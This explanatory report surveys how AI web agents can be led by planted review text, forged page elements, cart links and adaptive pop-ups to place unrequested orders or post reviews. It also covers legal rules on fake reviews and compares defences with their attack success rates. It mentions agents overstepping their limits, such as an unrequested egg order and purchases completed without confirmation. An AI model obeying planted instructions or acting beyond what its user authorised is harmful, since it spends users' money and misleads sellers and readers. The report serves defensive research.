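In April, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements it claims make children taller, of using reviews from its employees and offering customers free products or discounts for five-star reviews. According to the FTC, bots also ran social media profiles that posed as real users. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but because the company and its owners couldn't afford the full amount, it suspended most of the judgment once they paid $750,000.

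In May, the federal government and Illinois sued Premium Home Service over thousands of listings for home repair companies that didn't exist. According to the FTC, the complaint alleges that the company posted fake five-star reviews to dilute real customers' one-star reviews. The Department of Justice seeks an injunction, civil penalties and redress for consumers. None of the allegations involves a customer's web agent.

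The UK banned fake reviews in April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises sites that publish reviews to have systems for detecting, investigating and acting on suspected fakes, and notes that fines can reach 10% of global turnover. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is investigating Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists over concerns about misleading reviews. When it announced the investigations, the CMA had not concluded whether any of the companies had broken the law. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that all five cases were still open in October.

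The EU's ban on fake reviews, added to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, took effect in May 2022. A site that presents reviews as coming from real customers must take reasonable steps to check that they do. Checking that the reviewer bought the product might satisfy that duty but still let through a real customer's review that an attacker had altered.

### When the account's owner intended nothing

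An owner whose agent posts a false review faces little risk under these rules but more under defamation law. In the US, a business that sues over a false statement must generally show that the defendant was at least negligent. An owner who knew nothing about the post has a good defence, but it weakens if they ignored earlier signs that the agent was posting unasked, or left the review up after learning of it. A site's terms are stricter, since they often make the account holder responsible for everything done through the account, regardless of fault.

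The attacker is the obvious person to hold responsible, but may be hard to identify. The planted text might come from a disposable account, and the business that benefits from it could deny any involvement.

The FTC's reversal in its case against Rytr suggests that the agency would now be reluctant to pursue a web agent's provider just because its product can produce fake reviews. Rytr's AI writing assistant had allowed subscribers to generate false reviews, and a 2024 settlement order banned the company from offering any service that generated them. According to Mondaq, the FTC set the order aside in December 2025 because it found the original complaint legally inadequate and the order an undue burden on AI innovation. The comparison is imperfect because Rytr's subscribers asked for the text and posted it themselves, while a web agent can post a review its user never wanted.

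The UK regulator expects more of providers. When Meta launched Muse in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers of personal agents must understand and act on the risks, and that their terms shouldn't surprise consumers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had already changed its terms after discussions with the regulator. The change protects the agent's user, but not a seller whose rating falls because of someone else's agent. In the US, such a seller can't sue under the FTC's rule, which only the government can enforce. The seller would need another claim, such as defamation or unfair competition, and a defendant they can identify.

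## Checks by the agent, the browser, the website and the payment system

If a planted review leads an agent to try to order the fax machine, the agent's program can refuse the click, the browser can ask the user to confirm, the shop can require a fresh login, and the card issuer can decline the charge. The agent's program has the user's request to check the order against, but the shop and the card issuer usually see only the account and the amount. The card issuer can't stop an agent from posting an unrequested review, because posting one involves no payment.

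### The model's own resistance

The first check happens when the model reads the review and either ignores or follows the planted instruction. Developers train models to ignore such instructions and publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. This check adds almost no work for the user, because it doesn't need approval prompts or help from websites.

The attack success rates Anthropic reported for its browser agents fell quickly in 2025. In August, attacks on a preview of its Chrome extension succeeded in 23.6% of tests without added safeguards and in 11.2% with them. In November, the company reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, against an attacker who could adapt the text over many attempts. In a separate test in the Opus 4.5 system card, which wasn't limited to browsers, a single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, but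 at least one of ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time.

Anthropic has since released newer models, which may resist better. But a model with a low average rate of successful attacks can still be vulnerable to some kinds of attack. Opus 4.5, for example, accepted a third of the forged page elements in Choi and colleagues' tests. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) argues for checks outside the model, citing OpenAI's concession that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

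### Limiting the agent to the controls it needs

A program could disable the "Buy Now" button while the agent summarises reviews, but it would first have to identify what each button does. It could use a language model for this, but a model reading the whole page would also read the planted review. Prismata, the defence by Villa, Tan and colleagues, avoids this by showing the model only a small part of the page at a time.

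A web page is a tree of nested elements. The "Buy Now" button might be inside a product panel, which is inside the main part of the page. For each button, link and form field, Prismata gives a model the user's task and this chain of enclosing elements, and asks whether the task requires that control. The model receives nothing else from the page, so a review in another branch of the tree can't influence the answer.

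Prismata also works out who wrote each part of the page. It starts at the top of the tree and moves down one level at a time, without showing the model the levels below. When it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it labels everything below as user content before the model reads any reviews. Marketplace sellers and outside advertisers have their own labels. No element can receive a more trusted label than the element that contains it.

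Another model then reads only the user's task and decides which kinds of content the agent needs. An ordinary program removes the rest, makes the necessary reviews read-only and rejects any click on a control the agent may not use. The agent in the fax machine example could read the reviews but couldn't press "Buy Now" or reply to a reviewer.

In tests on WebArena with GPT-5.4 mini, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without an attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. The cost of running the models rose by about half. The attacks were pop-ups and counted as successful if the agent clicked them, so the attack success rates don't measure unrequested orders or reviews.

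Cart links expose a gap in Prismata's design. Villa and colleagues examined 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on real pages and found 94 that enclosed a control without any earlier sign that the content was untrusted. They consider 79 of these low-risk because they are ordinary links, and a GET request on a well-built site shouldn't change anything, but opening a cart link changes the cart. Prismata's permissions apply to page elements, so an agent that can open an address directly could read a cart link in a read-only review and open it. The agent in the main tests had no command for doing this.

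Prismata also helps less when the user wants to buy something, because the "Buy Now" button has to stay enabled and a dishonest review can still influence which product the agent chooses.

### Hiding untrusted text from the agent

SPIDES, the defence by Zverev and colleagues, lets the agent work on a page without reading its reviews. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label each part of their pages as trusted or untrusted. The operators also use the labels to specify which sites may receive private information, such as a saved address. SPIDES replaces each untrusted passage with a placeholder, so the agent might receive "Latest review: [var_2]" instead of the review.

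The agent can pass the placeholder to a second, quarantined model, which reads the review but can't click anything. The second model's answer becomes another placeholder, which the agent can give to the user without reading it. The agent could deliver a summary of the fax machine's reviews this way. A planted instruction might distort the summary, but it couldn't make the agent place an order.

Some tasks require the agent to read the reviews itself, for example to decide which product to buy. The agent can request the text from SPIDES, but SPIDES then treats all the agent's later actions as possibly influenced by that text. The user must approve every later click, form submission or newly opened address on a trusted site. This includes cart links, because SPIDES doesn't treat GET requests as harmless.

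Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 simulated websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the output of any model that has read untrusted text. No attack succeeded with any of the five models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With two of the models, SPIDES completed more tasks than the unprotected agent did, partly because hiding passwords and phishing messages prevented some refusals by the model provider's safety filters.

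*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) proposes SOPGuard, a defence that asks the user before information moves from one site to another. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard. It doesn't ask the user when a review makes an agent order from the same shop, because nothing moves between sites.

The SPIDES result depends on the user's approvals. Agents needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and the researchers assumed that the user always recognises an unsafe request. Yan's study of unrequested travel insurance showed that real users don't always do so. SPIDES also needs shops to label their pages correctly, so it offers little protection from a shop that adds a warranty to the cart, because the shop would label its own additions as trusted.

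#### Passing on numbers only

A simpler approach is to let information from reviews reach the agent only in forms that can't contain an instruction. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. In the paper's shopping agent, a quarantined model reads each review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The agent that does the shopping receives the median scores and the number of reviews.

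The researchers tested the defence with GPT-4o on 500 requests in the simulated shop WebShop. Without the defence, planted reviews steered the agent away from the right product in 31.7% of the cases where it would otherwise have chosen that product. With the defence, they never did. The agent completed 22.4% of requests correctly with the defence and 21.8% without it. The attack aimed to prevent a purchase, so the test doesn't directly show how the defence handles unrequested orders, although a score such as 7 can't contain an instruction to buy anything.

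A dishonest review can still give a bad product a 10, and the agent also reads the rest of the product page, including text that a seller might have written. The protection reduces performance more when a task needs more detail. When the same researchers protected a bug-fixing agent, its success rate fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, because a few numbers and categories couldn't convey everything in a bug report.

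### Correcting the cart before checkout

When a shop adds a warranty to the cart, the agent's next click is correct for the task but would also buy the warranty. Blocking the click would prevent the purchase the user requested as well as the warranty. Veer, a defence by Yang and colleagues, removes the warranty first and then lets the agent continue.

Veer first records what the user's instruction authorises, and web pages can't add to that record. Before each action, it predicts the result from the current page and what it has kept from earlier pages. If the prediction includes a warranty the user didn't authorise, Veer specifies what has to change, what has to stay, such as the kettle the user wants, and what the cart should contain afterwards. It plans the whole correction before clicking anything, because trial clicks could change the cart further. It then carries out the plan one step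 at a time, checking each result and replanning if the page responds unexpectedly. When the cart is right, the agent resumes its task.

Yang and colleagues tested Veer with GPT-5.6 Luna on WebDecept and on TrickyArena, the test sites that Ersoy and colleagues built. The table gives percentages of runs, first without Veer and then with it. The last column counts only runs that completed the task and avoided every misleading design.

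| Test | Misleading design succeeded | Task completed | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one design | 29.5 → 4.5 | 80.7 → 86.4 | 60.2 → 85.2 |
| TrickyArena, several designs | 54.4 → 14.7 | 66.2 → 72.1 | 38.2 → 67.6 |
| WebDecept | 37.5 → 0.3 | 47.6 → 41.0 | 28.6 → 41.0 |

On the WebDecept tasks with an added donation, the unprotected agent accepted the donation in 37 of 45 runs, and the agent with Veer never did. Veer also stopped all 45 purchases with an inflated total. In earlier tests by Shi and colleagues, detailed written rules had mostly failed to stop such purchases. Blocking them accounts for some of the drop in completed tasks, because WebDecept offers no safe way to finish once the price has changed.

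The researchers also tested a version of Veer that blocked unsafe actions without correcting the page. It completed 51.1% of TrickyArena's single-design tasks, compared with 86.4% for the full version, so blocking alone can reduce the number of completed tasks by more than a third.

Veer can correct only what it can detect and undo through the website. It would miss a charge that the shop adds on its server after the order, and a vague request gives it little to compare the cart with. The tests covered misleading designs but not planted instructions, and they included no reviews or votes.

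### Logins, site limits and embedded frames

The simplest check in the browser is to run the agent without the user's logins. OpenAI's Atlas browser, for example, has a logged-out mode for its agent. A logged-out agent can read the fax machine's public reviews and summarise them, but it has no saved card to pay with and no account to post from. At most, it can usually fill a guest cart that the user will never see. Logging out doesn't affect a summary of public reviews, but it does rule out tasks that need an account, such as checking an order or buying with saved details.

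Browsers can also limit which sites an agent visits. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes two such limits. Chrome tries to restrict its agent to sites related to the task, although it is unclear how those sites are chosen. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome blocks sensitive categories such as banking. Either limit could stop a review on one site from sending the agent to another, but neither helps when the review and the "Buy Now" button are on the same site.

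Ordinary browsers separate sites through the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading or changing another site's pages. As Zenity noted, an agent can undo that separation. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven AI browsers and extensions in January and February 2026 to see how far each agent's access went. They built test pages with frames, parts of a page that load content from elsewhere, and asked each agent to summarise the pages or answer questions about them.

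Four of the seven agents read frames from other sites: Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox didn't. The researchers demonstrated an attack on Atlas in which a page got the agent to copy text from another site's frame into a form that submitted itself. They also found that some browsers met the conditions for forging actions on other sites, which an advert might use to cause an order. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack.

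Firefox was the most restrictive. Its agent received only the text of the outer page, after the user clicked a button to summarise it. It couldn't operate websites, so it couldn't place any order, requested or not.

#### Content from other companies

A browser that hides frames from unrelated sites still shows the agent a lot of outside content. Many pages load programs from other companies, and the browser treats whatever those programs write into the page as the site's own. Iqbal found that on 1,270 real pages, browsers wrongly attributed 58.7% of outside elements to the site.

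Iqbal's defence, INTACT, records which program created or changed each page element. It then shows the model one element at a time, so the model's input for the "Buy Now" button contains no review text. An ordinary program carries out only actions the element supports, and it requires the user's consent before acting on anything from an outside company. On 1,091 real pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Showing elements separately disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

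INTACT treats everything the site's own server delivers as trusted. If a shop stores its own reviews, INTACT doesn't treat a link in one of them as outside content, so it wouldn't require approval before the agent opened it. Iqbal's tests also covered one page at a time, while an unrequested order can take several pages.

### Approval prompts that describe the order

Agents differ in whether they ask before buying. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, ChatGPT's agent asks for approval before sensitive steps, while Comet carries on without asking once the user has started it. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet entered the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation.

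A useful prompt for an order would name the item, the quantity, the full price with delivery, the shop's web address, the account, the card and the delivery address. The user could then compare these details with what they asked for. In the case of the fax machine, seeing any order would be enough to alert them. For a review, the prompt should show the star rating, the full text and the name that will appear with it. Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests that the prompt should also list anything added in earlier steps, such as a donation.

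The browser should take these details from the checkout page or from the request itself. If the model writes the description, it may repeat its own mistake. For example, a forged page element could lead it to describe a "Buy Now" button as a "Read More" button. The approval should apply only to the order it describes. If the price rises from $45 to $60 before the agent clicks, the browser has to ask the user for approval again.

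Such prompts suit orders and reviews because both are fairly rare and easy to describe. A prompt for every cart addition or vote would interrupt the user constantly, and approval fatigue would soon make all the prompts less useful.

### Where a button leads

Some defences examine a screenshot of the page before the agent clicks. But the screenshot shows only a button's label, while the address the button opens is in the page's HTML. A "Continue" button looks the same whether it opens more reviews, a fake login page or a link that adds items to the cart.

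In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defences against an attacker who adapts to them. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, consists of 360 pages that imitate ten real websites. Each page shows an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a notice that the session has expired, with a button that leads to a file download, a fake login or a request for permissions. The attacker could test up to nine revised versions of each pop-up, changing its wording and appearance in response to feedback from the defence.

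After these revisions, an agent working from screenshots alone completed the harmful action in 91.87% of runs, averaged across ten defences. An agent that also received a list of page elements did so in 91.99% of runs, averaged across eleven defences. Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so the rates may be lower for commercial agents.

One defence, SnapGuard, initially reduced the pop-ups' success rate against the second agent to 15.9%, but the revised pop-ups succeeded 80.6% of the time. SnapGuard's alarms had mostly come from a measure of the page's visual complexity, which the attacker could change without changing where the button led. After the researchers retrained another detector, WARD, on their own attack pages, it stopped every unrevised attack but raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the other.

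Access to the HTML alone isn't enough, because WARD is designed to use it and still missed most attacks before the retraining. A more reliable check would use an ordinary program to read the button's destination and compare it with the sites the task allows. That would catch a fake login on an unknown site, but not a cart link on the shop's own site unless the program also had information about what that address does.

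### Finding the request that matters

A browser could avoid many of these problems by letting the agent click freely and holding back only the request that places the order or publishes the review. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a system to test agents safely on live websites. It has 153 everyday tasks on 144 sites, including purchases, bookings and applications.

For each task, a person first completed the steps and marked the final request that would make the change. The mark specified the request's address pattern, method and required fields. When a later run produced a matching request, the system saved its contents and blocked it before it reached the site. In a check where people completed all 153 tasks, the system blocked every final request and no ordinary page loads.

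This shows that, at least on sites where a single request decides the outcome, that request can usually be identified. The researchers left out tasks whose effects they couldn't control this way. The same technique could hold an order while the browser showed the user its details, whether the agent had followed a planted instruction or misread a button.

But people had to mark each request by hand, and they knew the task in advance. Nobody would mark the order request for a task that only asks for a summary. A browser would need a list of the order, review and vote requests on every site it visits, and someone would have to update it when a site changed. ceLLMate, a defence by Meng and colleagues, asks website operators to supply such a list. It blocks requests that the user's task doesn't call for, but it doesn't check whether planted text influenced a request that the task allows. If the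 user wants to buy a fax machine, planted text could still lead the agent to order the wrong one.

### Checks on the website

A website's developers know what each request does, so they are in the best position to add a check to the right one. The first step is to accept changes only by POST, so that an agent can't post a comment or cast a vote just by opening an address. This adds no work for customers, but a shop that wants cart links has to make an exception for them. Like an anti-forgery token, requiring POST doesn't stop an agent that clicks the real button.

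#### Confirmation and fresh login

An extra confirmation page helps little, since the agent can click through it too. The site has to ask for something only the user can provide. For example, it could ask for a fingerprint or a code on the user's phone before it accepts an order to a new address or publishes a review. The message that comes with the code should describe the action so the user knows what they are approving.

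A fresh login works as a check only if the agent can't complete it itself. An agent with access to the user's email can read a code sent there, and one with a password manager may be able to log in again. Requiring a login also delays purchases the user did want until the user responds, which removes much of the convenience of using an agent. A shop would probably reserve it for large orders, new addresses and first reviews. No published trial seems to have measured how many unrequested orders it would prevent or how many wanted orders the shop would lose.

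#### Undo periods

A site can also wait before it makes a change final. A shop could hold each order for 30 minutes before packing it, and a review site could email the author a copy of the review a day before publishing it. An action the user wanted still goes through without any further step, so the user loses only time. For groceries or a last-minute ticket, though, even a short delay may be unacceptable.

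An undo period helps only if the user finds out about the action before the period ends. The message notifying them should name the product or quote the review, and arrive somewhere the agent can't delete it. An undo period is nearly useless for votes, because few people would read a message about each one, and an early vote can influence other readers before anyone withdraws it.

#### Labels for agent traffic

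A site that could identify requests from agents could check them more strictly without bothering everyone else. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets an agent add a digital signature to its requests so that a shop can verify who operates the agent. A shop could then require confirmation for orders from agents, and a review site could hold reviews from agents for moderation or label them for readers.

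Agents have a reason not to identify themselves, since some sites would block them. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent. A site that relies on voluntary labels would treat unlabelled agents as people.

### Spending limits and signed permissions

The payment system is the last check on an order. A spending limit caps the amount at a maximum set by the user, per purchase or per month. It is easy to apply and doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it also doesn't depend on what the money buys. Operator's unrequested $31.43 egg order would have passed a $50 limit, while a $10 limit would have stopped it along with most grocery orders that a user might want.

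A single-use card number expires after one payment. If an agent uses it to start a free trial, later charges should fail, although the company may still claim that the user owes the money. The number also prevents a second order on the same card. It doesn't stop a first payment that the user didn't want, and it gives no protection if the shop account already has an ordinary card on file.

Newer protocols attach more detailed conditions to a payment. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, the agent gives the shop a payment token in place of the user's card number. The token works for one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. If planted text sends the agent to a different shop, that shop can't charge the token.

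Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also announced in September 2025, uses permissions that the user signs digitally, which it calls mandates. In its original design, there are two ways to buy:

- If the user is present, the shop prepares a cart with the exact items and price, and the user signs it. A later change to the cart makes the signature invalid.
- If the user is away, they sign a set of conditions in advance, such as the kind of product and the highest price. The agent may then buy only something that meets them.

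The card network and issuer learn from a further mandate that an agent took part. If a dispute follows, the signed record can show whether the order matched what the user approved. If Fowler had signed a condition of one dozen eggs for no more than $10, including fees, the $31.43 order would have failed.

These permissions can still allow unrequested purchases. A user may sign a cart without noticing that it includes a warranty, and if the conditions are broad, the agent may buy the wrong fax machine at a permitted price. The protocols also apply only when both the agent and the shop use them. An agent that goes through an ordinary checkout with a saved card doesn't have to present a mandate.

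Payment checks can't stop an agent from posting a review, because posting one involves no payment. The shop doesn't require a token or a mandate, and the card issuer receives no message it could refuse. Payment checks can't stop votes or cart additions either, though they may still catch an unwanted item when the agent tries to order it. A shop could in principle require the user's signature on the text of a review, as AP2 requires one on a cart, but that would be a check by the website rather than the payment system.

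### How the checks apply to four actions

The table is for a logged-in agent, except in the row on logged-out browsing. Several entries are inferences from how a check works, because few of the tests measured these actions.

| Check | Cart addition | Order | Review | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own resistance | Stops many planted instructions | The same | The same | The same |
| Disabling unneeded controls (Prismata) | Stops the button, but perhaps not a cart link | Stops it unless the task is a purchase | Stops it unless the task is to post | Stops it unless the task is to vote |
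| Hiding untrusted text (SPIDES) | Stops planted text or asks the user | The same | The same | The same |
| Correcting the page (Veer) | Removes extras the shop added | Corrects the cart before ordering | Untested | Untested |
| Logged-out browsing | Allows only a guest cart | Stops orders with saved details | Stops it where posting needs an account | Stops it where voting needs an account |
| Detailed approval prompt | Too frequent to be practical | Works if the user reads it | Works if it shows the text and account | Too frequent to be practical |
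| Changes by POST only | Stops links, but also breaks cart links | Stops links, not buttons | Stops links, not buttons | Stops links, not buttons |
| Fresh login | Too much trouble | Works if the agent can't complete it | Works if the agent can't complete it | Too much trouble |
| Undo period | Unnecessary, since the user can remove the item | Helps if the user notices before dispatch | Helps if the user notices before publication | Little help |
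| Label for agent traffic | Lets the shop discount it as a sign of demand | Lets the shop ask for confirmation | Lets the site hold or mark it | Lets the site ignore it |
| Spending limit, single-use card or signed permission | No effect until checkout | Stops payments outside the set terms | No effect | No effect |
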